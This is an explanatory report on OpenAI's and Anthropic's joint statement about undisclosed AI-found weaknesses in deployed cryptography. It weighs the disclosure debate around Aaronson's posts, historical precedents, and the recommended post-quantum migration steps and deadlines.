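The statement omits most of what an engineer would want to know first.

| Question | Answer in the joint statement |
|---|---|
| Which schemes are affected? | "Some of the cryptography that protects the internet" |
| How severe are the weaknesses? | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |
| Would an attacker need a quantum computer? | None |
| How did the researchers find them? | While testing unreleased models; methods withheld |
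| When did they find them? | "In recent months"; exact timelines withheld |
| Are both companies' findings the same? | None |
| Who outside the companies has checked them? | None |

The companies said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. They did not comment on the other omissions, which included estimates of how much computation an attack would take and which key sizes it would work against. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the weaknesses amount to a theoretical attack, a practical one or something short of either.

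The undisclosed weaknesses differ most sharply from the lattice papers in their lack of outside checking. Anthropic released 541 pages and computer-checked proofs for the lattice papers, and CIRG published an assessment the same day. The nearest equivalent for the undisclosed weaknesses is a remark by Whitehouse, who said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." His remark carries some weight because Britain's government has its own expert cryptographers. But the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Martin's report does not mention a separate British check. Whitehouse declined to identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the NSA.

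Before the companies made their statement, several well-known people had tried to guess which cryptographic system the discovery affected, and Soghoian collected their remarks. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might concern common elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier added to a post of 3 December that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken. He noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Soghoian also took Matthew Prince of Cloudflare to be advising people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

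OpenAI and Anthropic named no scheme on 5 December, so the earlier guesses remain unconfirmed and are no better supported than before. Valsorda was reasoning from a list of methods that the NSA had not described as broken, and Schneier was repeating what one unnamed person had told him. The remarks may also share a source, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

### Restrictions on the findings and the models

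Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The tighter security is needed because someone who stole a model that had found a weakness might be able to make it find the weakness again without seeing the original notes. The companies did not say how many people still have access, whether anyone outside the two companies and the government is among them, or how they had tightened security.

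They are also increasing the safeguards on their models to prevent them "from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography." These safeguards will cover both the commercial models and the internal ones that the companies' own staff use. Including the internal models suggests that the companies want to control what their employees do with them, beyond the ordinary protection against misuse by customers.

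It is hard to tell how strict the safeguards will be, because much honest work in cryptography is developing attacks. CIRG's members used AI models to improve Anthropic's algorithm when they reviewed the lattice papers, and strict safeguards might stop the models from helping with the next such review. The companies did not mention exemptions for outside cryptographers.

OpenAI and Anthropic defended testing their own models' cryptographic abilities before release, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument against slowing legitimate research. They did not mention press reports that the government had asked them to stop some of that research.

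### What the press had already reported

Newspapers had reported the main facts in the statement two days earlier. On Thursday 3 December the *Financial Times* reported that unpublished breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic, not the lattice papers, had prompted the NSA's warning. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarised the story and added that RSA-2048 remained unbroken. A French summary, *L'IA menace-t-elle nos systèmes de chiffrement ?* (Claessens, 2026), described the breakthroughs as advances in cryptanalysis that suggested AI might threaten existing algorithms sooner than expected.

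The joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the main point of the *Financial Times* report, that the NSA had been responding to unpublished findings at the two companies. Constantin writes that the statement confirmed the report, but the companies did not mention RSA, so they did not confirm that RSA-2048 was safe.

The *New York Times* reported on the same Thursday that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. According to Faisal, the NSA had made the request weeks earlier, before the online rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

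OpenAI, at least, seems to have given an instruction of this kind. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using its AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. That would fit the NSA's reported request, though a cautious company could have done the same without being asked.

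The day after the statement, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, on the news site Axios, that the government and the leading AI companies had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and "to a lesser extent Google" had told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. This is the first sign that Google had anything to report, but Google did not sign the 5 December statement. The progress VandeHei describes is in mathematics and need not include a weakness in any particular scheme.

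VandeHei's account of the severity is more specific than anything the companies published. He writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could if they devoted enough computing power to it. That might mean running a known attack on a very large scale or having AI models search for a better one. The difference matters because only in the first case would the companies already have a complete method. VandeHei names no source for the passage, and neither company has publicly said anything like it.

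He also reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. Late on 6 December, US time, Wheatley (2026) reported in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that tighter restrictions were under consideration.

These reports help establish the order of events, but they do not include the dates of discovery. The conversations about progress in mathematics that began in the summer could have started before anyone found these weaknesses. However, the reported request to pause makes it likely that the NSA was worried about the companies' work before Aaronson wrote his first post.

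### The official comments of that day

The companies and the government had coordinated their messages. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), they wanted to avoid repeating the confusion earlier in the week, when even security experts had struggled to tell how serious the warnings were. The White House shared the companies' statement on X together with one from Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence and chairs the administration's task force on advanced AI.

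Clayton wrote that it was critical for the companies to behave responsibly and serve the interests of Americans and everyone else, as they had promised in an agreement he called the White House Accord. He called their cooperation with the government essential to national security and America's commercial leadership. His comments are evidence that the government approved of how the companies had handled the matter, but they include no technical information or other details about what the companies had found.

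A US official whom Caputo and colleagues do not name said more bluntly, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food." The official added that terrible scenarios were even less likely as long as companies and the government worked together. This was useful to people who feared that an attack was already under way, but it did not address engineers' worry about how long the affected schemes would remain safe.

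Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes of the statement, then fell back to around $43,200 by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). It had closed near $59,600 on Tuesday, the day before the NSA's warning. Other factors may have affected the price, but the statement gave bitcoin's owners little reassurance because the companies did not say whether elliptic curves were affected.

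### The cryptographers' near-silence

Outside cryptographers had responded to the lattice papers within hours. The joint statement gave them far less to evaluate, and neither ABC News nor Caputo and colleagues quoted a cryptographer's reaction to it. The companies cited Goldwasser, but she wrote her *Fortune* article before the statement came out, so her argument about research is not an endorsement of the statement.

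Secrecy probably explains some of the silence. Soghoian wrote on 4 December that academic cryptographers had said very little about the private disclosures. He understood that those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, and thought that anyone who spoke out would risk losing access to information about the biggest event of their careers. If he is right, the people best able to correct a misleading statement are also the least free to speak. Their silence is therefore not evidence that they agree or disagree with the companies.

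Before the companies' statement, Rob Joyce, who used to work at the NSA, wrote on LinkedIn that people were reading too much into the government's advisories, which he thought described a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. The companies' account, that there was no immediate threat but there was reason to hurry, is close to his reading. Joyce did not claim to know the findings and was interpreting the same public texts as everybody else.

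### Aaronson's second claim and the wilder rumours

On 27 November Aaronson had vouched for one theoretical result, which turned out to be in the lattice papers. He had also reported rumours of further results, including breaks that would immediately put working systems at risk, but declined to vouch for those.

The joint statement supports part of this second claim by confirming that both companies had further results and that these concerned cryptography in use. It also strengthens Aaronson's post of 25 November. The lattice papers had borne out his talk of "bombshells" only if he meant cryptanalysis in general. The undisclosed weaknesses come closer to supporting the more alarming reading, that the labs had found something wrong with deployed systems. They do not fully support it, because a weakness can make a scheme easier to attack without making an attack practical. His prediction that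 AI's algorithms will break deployed cryptosystems remains unconfirmed.

The companies denied that there was an immediate threat, contradicting the part of the rumours that was frightening, at least to the general public. Whitehouse and the unnamed US official agreed with them. They had all been told about the findings or were speaking for a government that had, so their denial is more credible than the rumours, whose source Aaronson could not trace. But they all also wanted to prevent a panic, and nobody outside can check what they said.

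Nobody can tell whether the rumours that reached Aaronson were about these weaknesses. They may have exaggerated these weaknesses, the lattice result, or something the companies have still not mentioned, and some may have been invented.

The claim that an AI lab had cracked RSA-2048 remains unconfirmed, and the companies did not say whether RSA was affected. Faisal's summary and VandeHei's report both count against the rumour, but neither is a denial from a company. Du Sautoy's suggestion that somebody had solved factoring and kept quiet also remains unconfirmed. He was right that the companies were hiding something about the cryptography people rely on, but there is still no public evidence that it was a fast way to factor.

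Headlines that described encryption as already broken went beyond the evidence. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) appeared the day after the NSA's notice, but the agency had written only of discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems". Tangermann noted in the article that no AI company had announced an algorithm for cracking schemes such as RSA. Two days later, OpenAI and Anthropic used the word "weaknesses", which does not support the headline either.

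The companies did not mention the rumour about P versus NP, but their statements count against it more than against the other rumours. A fast, usable method for solving every problem in NP would break ML-KEM and ML-DSA along with the older schemes. The companies say their findings leave those two standards unaffected. If that is true, their findings do not include such a method, and the outcome Matthew Green feared most in July, with AI undermining all the hard problems at once, had not happened by 5 December.

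## Were Aaronson's posts and the companies' secrecy justified?

Most of Aaronson's critics made up their minds before 5 December, when the rumours seemed to amount to four theoretical papers. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the fullest case against him in *Cryptopocalypse*, published on 1 December, the day after the papers came out.

### The case against Aaronson

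Recht accused AI companies, cryptocurrency promoters and theoretical computer scientists of irresponsibly spreading rumours. He said the alarm began when Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" the labs were withholding major results, and that *The Guardian* and Elon Musk then spread it. Recht posted a joke about complexity classes on the Saturday and watched people plead with Grok, the chatbot on X, to tell them they would be safe. He called the papers "a total nothing result" when they appeared on Monday.

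His criticism is partly fair. Nobody can protect a bank or a Bitcoin wallet against an unspecified attack, so most of Aaronson's readers could only worry about the news or repeat it.

Recht is less fair about who caused the alarm. People on X had been speculating since October, well before Aaronson's post. Recht also quotes the "virtually certain" sentence but leaves out the doubts Aaronson expressed right after it, so Aaronson appears to have vouched for more than he did.

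A *Financial Times* newsletter called Aaronson's post "a very annoying blog post". Aaronson first complained that the newspaper had called him very annoying, then corrected himself after a reader pointed out that the words described the post. This complaint is milder than Recht's, because it is annoying when someone says he knows a secret but won't reveal it, even if everything he says is true.

By Aaronson's account, hundreds of people on social media called him a rumour-monger, an attention-seeker or worse, and one demanded that the University of Texas fire him. That critic, an investor in the quantum-computing company D-Wave, thought it absurd to suggest that ordinary computers could threaten cryptography. He was wrong, because nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers quickly.

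Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, concluded on 5 December that much of the early talk looked like a misinterpretation of Aaronson's post, though he could see why it had caused some panic. Part of the confusion came from the word "bombshell". In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) noted on 30 November that a result can be a bombshell to cryptographers without breaking any encrypted traffic. Cryptographers expect attacks to improve and design schemes with a safety margin, so even a dramatic improvement may only use up some of that margin. A specialist could therefore read the post calmly, but most of the people who saw the "bombshell" sentence that week were not specialists, and in the paragraph before it Aaronson had predicted that new algorithms would break systems in use.

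### His defence

Aaronson defended himself on 30 November, in the post about the leaked paper title. He wrote that his crime was that he "refused to lie" when commenters asked him directly. He said that in 21 years of blogging he had always answered questions as openly and honestly as he could, however much people mocked him for it.

Aaronson compared the companies' secret to a cat in a bag. He had heard meowing and was almost certain of the cat, which stood for the lattice result. He had also heard rumours that the bag contained venomous snakes and live Ebola, meaning breaks that would endanger working systems at once. He could not dismiss these rumours but did not know how far to believe them.

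Aaronson could have declined to answer instead of either lying or saying yes. That is harder for someone who normally answers everything, because readers would have taken a refusal as a yes. He could also have replied in the comments and kept the subject out of a post whose title was an obscenity repeated four times in capitals. He wrote in that post that he did not want the cryptography to overshadow the mathematics, and leaving it out would have been the surest way to prevent that.

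In the comic dialogue of 27 November, Aaronson tells the journalist that he is trying to be both truthful and responsible, "which is hard", but the journalist interrupts before he can explain why.

Aaronson's stronger defence is that he said what he did not know. He was sure that something existed, and it did. He said he was unsure what it was, and when he knew more two days later, he said so. He correctly predicted a theoretical result that would not immediately endanger anyone. The comparison with the bag fits his 27 November post well but is generous to the 25 November one, in which he had not yet separated the cat from the snakes. Many people had read the first post before the second appeared, and a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the original.

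### Recht's criticisms after 5 December

Four days after Recht wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found other weaknesses, in cryptography now in use, which were serious enough for the US government to issue a public warning. Recht had called the lattice work "the actual result", as if it were everything behind the rumours. Much of his case depended on that assumption, because people would have been frightened over nothing if the companies had only four harmless papers.

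Aaronson was too dismissive of the lattice papers, but that is a separate matter because the undisclosed weaknesses have nothing to do with them. He described the target as one particular proposed scheme, but the algorithm applies to the problems behind standards that browsers already use. CIRG, the outside panel, took it seriously enough to ask for alternatives.

Recht's complaint about the RSA-2048 rumour holds up much better, because there is still no public evidence for the rumour. Schneier quotes a reason for doubt from Moxie Marlinspike, co-founder of the messaging app Signal. Marlinspike thinks AI models do well in mathematics partly because they can connect specialties that no single person knows. He sees fewer neglected connections in factoring, because it is so famous that anyone who made a related advance in another field would probably have thought of applying it there. This is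 a sensible argument about one of AI's advantages, but a model might also succeed by working on the problem longer and harder than people have.

Recht also accused Anthropic of running a scare campaign. The company did little to calm people that weekend, but the evidence that it meant to scare them is weak. It kept quiet for five days, then published a result with a reassurance. The NSA's reported request to confine such research to a small team is a more ordinary explanation for its silence.

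It makes more sense to judge Aaronson's decision to post by what he knew on 25 November than by the later confirmation. He did not know then what the companies had found, but it was reasonable to tell people, along with his doubts, that reliable sources had convinced him the companies were withholding something. His first wording was careless, and he had been misquoted often enough to expect trouble.

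### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers have a standard procedure for revealing security flaws, called coordinated or responsible disclosure. The finder first tells the people who can fix the flaw, and the two sides agree on a publication date. The fix goes out, and then the finder publishes the details. The date matters because a manufacturer may never fix the flaw if it doesn't expect the details to be published.

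In February 2017, for example, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic told Infineon that its chips were generating weak RSA keys. They went public in October, which gave Infineon and its customers eight months to prepare. Estonia still had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards until their holders updated them.

The NSA used the same vocabulary in a December notice, crediting the AI companies with coming to the government to "responsibly disclose" their discoveries (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Anthropic and OpenAI say that they reported the weaknesses promptly and have consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They also stress the need to move quickly.

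Anthropic had an easier decision in the summer, when Claude helped find an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Nobody yet depended on HAWK, so Anthropic had no users to protect by waiting. It published the attack, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme from NIST's competition. Greg Wetmore, who works for Entrust, which sells post-quantum products, called this encouraging in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026). He was right, because the competition is meant to expose weak candidates.

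### The delay over the lattice papers

Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic hadn't released the lattice paper once rumours began, since it posed no imminent threat. Recht, who agrees with him about little else, thought there was "absolutely no need to embargo these results". He wrote that the company could have posted the papers online and boasted about them, and nothing would have happened.

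They have a point that the secret was leaking badly. According to Recht, Anthropic employees had presented the work at a conference at MIT on 16 November, and the company sent out drafts the same day. So many researchers knew the secret that it was unlikely to last long, and outsiders were hearing fragments of it without the reassuring parts.

Still, Recht was too confident that nothing would have happened. Anthropic was about to publish 541 pages on a quantum attack against the mathematical problems that the world's new encryption standards rely on. Without an independent opinion, some organisations might have stopped adopting those standards and kept older, weaker protection. The short delay was worthwhile because CIRG's members used the two weeks to estimate how much computation an attack would take, and the public received their assessment on the same day as the papers.

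It did not justify complete silence, because Anthropic could have announced on 26 or 27 November that it had a theoretical result, that outside experts were checking it and that it endangered no system in use. But reporters would immediately have asked whether the company had anything else. If Anthropic already knew about the undisclosed weaknesses, it could not truthfully have said no, and refusing to answer would have revived the rumours. It probably did know, since the NSA had reportedly asked both companies weeks earlier to pause such research. The companies have not published the dates, and they did not explain the timing of the lattice papers in their joint statement.

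### Why a mathematical flaw is harder to handle

Coordinated disclosure works best when one organization can fix the flaw. If a programmer at Apple makes a mistake, Apple can correct it and send the fix to a billion phones within days. The attack is then fairly harmless, and whoever found the flaw can publish the attack.

Nobody owns the mathematics behind an encryption scheme, and thousands of organisations have built it into browsers, payment terminals, passports, cars and satellites. No single patch will remove the flaw from all of them. Both ends of a connection must support the replacement before either can rely on it, and no repair can protect messages an eavesdropper has already recorded. The replacement also depends on an unproved assumption, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out, so it might have a flaw of its own.

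Public-key cryptography is especially exposed. Schneier says it has a higher "math-to-muddle ratio" than shared-key ciphers such as AES. AES scrambles data through repeated rounds of deliberately messy operations, and if someone finds a better attack, designers can often add rounds or lengthen the key. Public-key schemes need a clean mathematical relation between the two keys, which gives a talented human or AI mathematician more structure to exploit.

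An older case shows how long replacement can take. In 2004 the Chinese cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun and her colleagues showed how to make two different files with the same fingerprint under MD5, a hash function then in common use. An attacker who can do this may be able to transfer a valid signature from a harmless file to a harmful one. Experts told everybody to stop using MD5 for signatures, but years later a Microsoft service was still issuing certificates that relied on it. In 2012 researchers discovered that Flame, a spying program, had exploited this to pass itself off as a genuine Windows update.

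Eight years of published warnings had not been enough to get everyone to replace the affected schemes. If the companies wait for that before they publish, they may be waiting into the 2030s. They also can't privately tell everyone who needs to make the change, because that would amount to telling the public. Ordinary disclosure rules therefore give them a reason to keep the methods secret for now, but no obvious date for publishing them.

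### Goldwasser's argument

Shafi Goldwasser (2026) published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* in *Fortune* the day before the joint statement. Goldwasser is an MIT professor who received the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to give cryptography its mathematical foundations. She thinks researchers should be careful about when they publish a dangerous discovery, but she opposes slowing down the research that leads to such discoveries. People were starting to confuse the two.

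Cryptographers trust a scheme because many capable people have openly tried to break it and failed, so less research would mean less reason to trust it. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematics to one country or a handful of companies. If American researchers stop looking for a weakness, a hostile government can keep looking, and the defenders will be the last to learn what it finds. She would rather her own side find the weakness first.

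The article discloses that Goldwasser has a business interest in the subject. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which makes a kind of software that usually relies on structured lattices. That might make her keen to reassure people about lattices, but it gives her no obvious reason to favour this disclosure policy.

Her argument holds better for rivals who can make the discovery themselves than for those who would have to steal it. Officials reportedly feared that China might steal the companies' work, and a method can be stolen only after someone has found it. Whether more research helps defenders therefore depends partly on how well the companies guard their results and how far behind their rivals are.

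OpenAI and Anthropic cite Goldwasser to defend testing their models' ability to break codes. They add that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that schemes become trusted by surviving repeated attacks. Their use of her argument is fair but selective, because she also called for coordination among AI companies, security agencies and the cryptographic research community. The companies describe close consultation with the government but do not mention consulting outside cryptographers about these weaknesses.

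The companies have added safeguards to their models, and OpenAI has reportedly told its researchers to avoid code-breaking mathematics. These measures may be prudent, but they slow research, which she warned against. They do most to slow honest outsiders, who have no secret copy of the results, while a foreign agency with its own models can carry on as before.

If Goldwasser is right that adversaries will eventually make the same discoveries, withholding a method only delays them, which helps only if people replace the vulnerable schemes in the meantime. The delay may be short, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, though perhaps not the same ones.

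### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Anyone with a computer can check Anthropic's lattice proofs, but people have to trust the companies, and the governments they told, that the undisclosed weaknesses are real and pose no immediate threat.

Before the warning, Schneier had written that the new lattice schemes were easier targets than RSA because people have studied them for less time. Two days later, the NSA was urging a faster move to those schemes. Schneier wrote that this surprised him, since all the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. The agency may have had an excellent reason, but even an expert like Schneier could not examine it.

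Secrecy also reduces the benefit of having AI attack these schemes, because other researchers cannot learn from an attack they never see or use it to design stronger schemes. Matthew Green welcomed AI's growing skill at cryptanalysis in remarks that Willison quoted in July, but he was talking about a public capability that would improve the published literature.

The usual reply is that any useful detail would help attackers. This is clearly true of a full method. It is less clear for the name of the affected scheme or the size of the keys at risk, which users would value and which an attacker could not use as instructions. However, if the scheme were named, other people would know which one to study with their own AI models, and they would have much more reason to search for a weakness if they knew one existed. The companies can also argue that users don't need the name, because the recommended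 replacement is the same whichever of the older schemes is affected.

A middle course would be to let a few independent experts check the findings in confidence. The researcher Dan Kaminsky did something similar in 2008, after he found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses. He persuaded software makers to release fixes on the same day in July and asked everyone to wait a month for the details. Several specialists suspected that he was exaggerating, so he explained the flaw privately to two of them, who then said publicly that he was right. The details leaked within two weeks, after another researcher made a good guess, but by then the fixes were available.

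CIRG could do the same job now, and several of its members have already handled Anthropic's confidential drafts. The companies have not announced that CIRG or any other independent panel has examined the undisclosed weaknesses.

### Whether vague warnings cause panic

People who hear that something is wrong, but not what, tend to assume it is what they already feared. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Eli Ben-Sasson (2026), a cryptographer with nearly thirty years' experience, took the NSA's notice as support for his own warnings about quantum computers. The notice does discuss quantum computers, but the AI companies' discoveries were the new element. If he could read it that way, ordinary readers had little chance of judging what had changed.

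The clearest sign of alarm was the fall in bitcoin's price. Josiah Waters (2026), in *Bitcoin, Bonds, and the Extraordinary Cost of Wall Street’s Manufactured Prosperity*, dates the start of the sell-off to the NSA's notice. Bitcoin closed on Friday 4 December at $45,358, down 14% in a day and 24% in a week, and by Saturday morning it had fallen as low as $40,833, its lowest price since January 2024. Holders who sold lost about $9 billion in two days. Waters is an investor who had been predicting a collapse since January, so he has an interest in the story. A poor jobs report also came out that Friday, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost roughly $270 billion in value. The warning probably caused some of bitcoin's fall, but nobody can say how much.

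Silence would not have kept people calm either. The RSA rumour spread over Thanksgiving weekend, when neither the government nor the companies had issued any warning. A precise warning might have caused a worse panic if it had named a widely used scheme.

Officials could have offered more reassurance without revealing any secret. Schneier reprinted his 2018 argument that people could adapt even if all public-key cryptography failed. The GSM mobile-phone standard already identifies phones and distributes keys on a huge scale using only shared-key ciphers. Two people who had never met could collect pieces of a new key from five separate servers, none of which would know the whole key. Such systems would be clumsier and require more trust in the organisations that run them. But someone who knows they are possible is less likely to think a broken scheme would end private communication.

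### Who holds the knowledge

On 7 December, the technology analyst Dion Hinchcliffe (2026) objected in *The New Crypto Wars* to giving a few institutions a "permanent monopoly over discovery". Hinchcliffe wants faster defence and open research instead. The group with some knowledge of the discoveries is slightly larger than two companies and one government, since Britain's cyber agency knows of at least one and Cloudflare has received some kind of briefing. But most of the world's governments, banks and hospitals use the same cryptography and have no say in what they learn about it.

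The NSA's position is especially uncomfortable because it both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. A weakness it wants removed from its own networks could help it spy on others. Flame shows that this concern is realistic. Its makers used an MD5 attack variant that academic researchers had never seen, and *The Washington Post* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it together.

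There is also a close precedent for a company and the NSA agreeing to keep a method secret. In the 1970s, IBM's engineers were designing DES, which became the American standard cipher, when they discovered a powerful technique now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened DES against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the technique secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed this history in 1994 and said that publication would have reduced the United States' lead in cryptography.

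DES users were protected against differential cryptanalysis without knowing it, but the secrecy harmed outsiders. Engineers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987 without knowing about the technique, and Biham and Shamir used it to break FEAL.

The present secrecy is less one-sided, because the government has told everyone that a problem exists and recommended replacements that anyone can use. A bank in Brazil can follow that advice, but it still cannot tell how urgent the advice is. Neither company has said when or under what conditions it would publish its methods. Security researchers normally expect a deadline from anyone who asks them to keep quiet, and a promise to review the decision every year would partly answer Hinchcliffe's objection.

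## What preparation did they call for, and does the advice fit the findings?

Almost everyone who gave advice in the first week of December said to stop relying on RSA and elliptic curves and move to the NIST post-quantum standards sooner than planned. They disagreed more about how fast to go and how far to trust the replacements.

### The steps

The NSA gave the longest list of tasks. It told operators of national security systems to begin by finding every place where their equipment uses public-key cryptography. They were then to work out which uses are most at risk, write post-quantum requirements into new contracts, and plan to replace hardware they cannot update.

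*What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (R Street Institute, 2026) describes, in order, the six steps in the technical advisory that the agency published with its notice. After the inventory, operators switch off the weaker options in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. They set up new certificate authorities, which vouch for other people's public keys, and then reissue certificates and re-sign software. They update firmware, the software built into a device, and closely monitor anything they cannot fix. Some steps have to wait for others, since a certificate authority must exist before it can sign new certificates.

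Operators who can't yet use the new schemes may fall back on larger versions of the old ones, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. This fallback reveals nothing to outsiders about the undisclosed weaknesses, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified those sizes (Hurst, 2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*).

CISA signed the joint government statement, which asks industry to upgrade "expeditiously" but contains no technical steps. NIST (2026) told organisations on 3 December to start with their high-risk and critical systems, and to act with "both urgency and care". *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Anthropic's advice to keep migrating, combine old and new schemes, and build systems that can switch quickly if one scheme fails. CIRG recommended all of this, plus higher security levels and a wider choice of schemes.

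In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) advised engineers to protect key agreement first, then prepare to replace signatures. He put this ahead of all other cryptographic work, though he allowed that flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer might matter more. He advised everyone else to make sure they can install updates.

### The dates

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they now plan to finish their own migration by mid-2027, and their critical systems before that. Their previous target was "several years out". The new target is well ahead of the official dates.

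| Who | What | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new US national security equipment | Buy only quantum-resistant products | From 1 January 2027 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Finish their own migration | First half of 2027 |
| Google and Cloudflare | Finish their own migration | 2029 |
| US agencies, most important systems | Replace key agreement | 31 December 2030 |
| US agencies, most important systems | Replace signatures | 31 December 2031 |
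| Users of NIST standards | Stop using RSA and elliptic curves | After 2035 |

The 2035 deadline is the oldest. In May 2022 President Biden ordered sensitive federal systems to migrate by then, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). President Trump's order of June 2026 led to the two earlier deadlines, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that these apply to agencies' "high-value assets". Otto describes the order as moving the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin report that agencies still have until 2035 to finish. Matishak and Martin's account fits the "high-value assets" wording better.

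On 27 October, NIST confirmed its own timetable for retiring quantum-vulnerable cryptography, in a report covered by EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the timetable deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, meaning people may still use them but should be moving to replacements. About five weeks later, Soghoian reports that NIST plans to release a more aggressive timetable soon.

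Google and Cloudflare both chose 2029 as their target because of progress in quantum computing, before anyone had heard of the undisclosed weaknesses. Google's target comes from Otto's report, and Cloudflare's comes from a company announcement listed on Cloudflare's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*.

If OpenAI and Anthropic finish by the end of June 2027, they will be three and a half years ahead of the federal date for key agreement and four and a half ahead of the one for signatures. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took their statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe was imminent. The new date is a better guide to how worried they are than the statement's wording, because replacing a company's encryption several years early costs money and takes engineers away from other work. The companies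 also know what the weaknesses are.

Their date is a poor target for everyone else, though, because both companies are young, run mostly modern software, and guard AI models that foreign governments would like to steal. They also depend on suppliers, since a website cannot finish replacing its signatures until certificate authorities sell the new kind of certificate and browsers accept it. Valsorda writes that post-quantum signatures are far less widely available than post-quantum key agreement. The companies have not said what they will count as finished.

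Several people warned against rushing. Soghoian fears a repeat of the year-2000 computer upgrade without the years of planning and testing that made it go smoothly, and he cites the recent failure at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of how network changes can go wrong. The R Street Institute distinguishes "immediately begin" from "immediately finish" and thinks trying to finish immediately would all but guarantee outages. It also points to a shortage of products, since only 16 post-quantum implementations had the certification that federal buyers need as of September. Otto reports that Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, asked most users for "a measured approach".

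A manager cannot tell from NIST's "urgency and care" what to do when the two conflict. A hospital that migrates quickly accepts a higher risk of an outage in return for a lower risk of an attack. It can estimate the risk of an outage from experience, but only the companies and a few governments have the information to estimate the risk of an attack. The secrecy therefore affects the decision about how fast to migrate more than the choice of what to migrate to.

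### Why data recorded today matters

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later. The recording contains the public keys from the start of each session, so anyone who finds a way to calculate the matching secret keys can read the whole session. The White House's June order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), gives this as one of its reasons for acting before large quantum computers exist.

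The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, attackers will be able to read some data while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose a clinic has to keep patient records private for 25 years and needs six years to migrate to new encryption. If it starts in 2026, it sends the last record under the old encryption in 2032, and that record has to stay secret until 2057. The clinic is safe only if nobody can break the old encryption for 31 years. A shop that can migrate in one year, and whose card payments stop being sensitive after three, needs the old encryption to hold for only four years.

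Most planning has treated z as the time until a large quantum computer arrives. The undisclosed weaknesses might shorten z, though outsiders cannot tell by how much. An organisation can still reduce y, but it cannot protect traffic that somebody has already recorded, which is why engineers want to upgrade key agreement first.

### A hybrid connection, step by step

Hybrid key agreement runs an old scheme and a new one side by side. The usual combination on the web pairs an elliptic-curve exchange called X25519 with ML-KEM-768, the middle of ML-KEM's three security levels. When a customer's browser connects to a bank that supports it, the two computers go through these steps:

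1. The browser creates two fresh key pairs, one for each scheme, and sends the bank both public keys. The elliptic-curve key takes up 32 bytes and the ML-KEM key 1,184.
2. The bank's server creates an elliptic-curve key pair of its own. It combines its secret key with the browser's public key to get a first shared secret.
3. The server generates a second shared secret and locks it with the browser's ML-KEM public key.
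4. The server sends back its elliptic-curve public key and the locked secret, 1,120 bytes in all.
5. The browser calculates the first secret from the server's public key, and unlocks the second with its ML-KEM secret key.
6. Both computers join the two secrets end to end and put the result through a hash function, which produces the keys for the session.
7. The server signs a record of the whole exchange, and the browser checks the signature against the bank's certificate.

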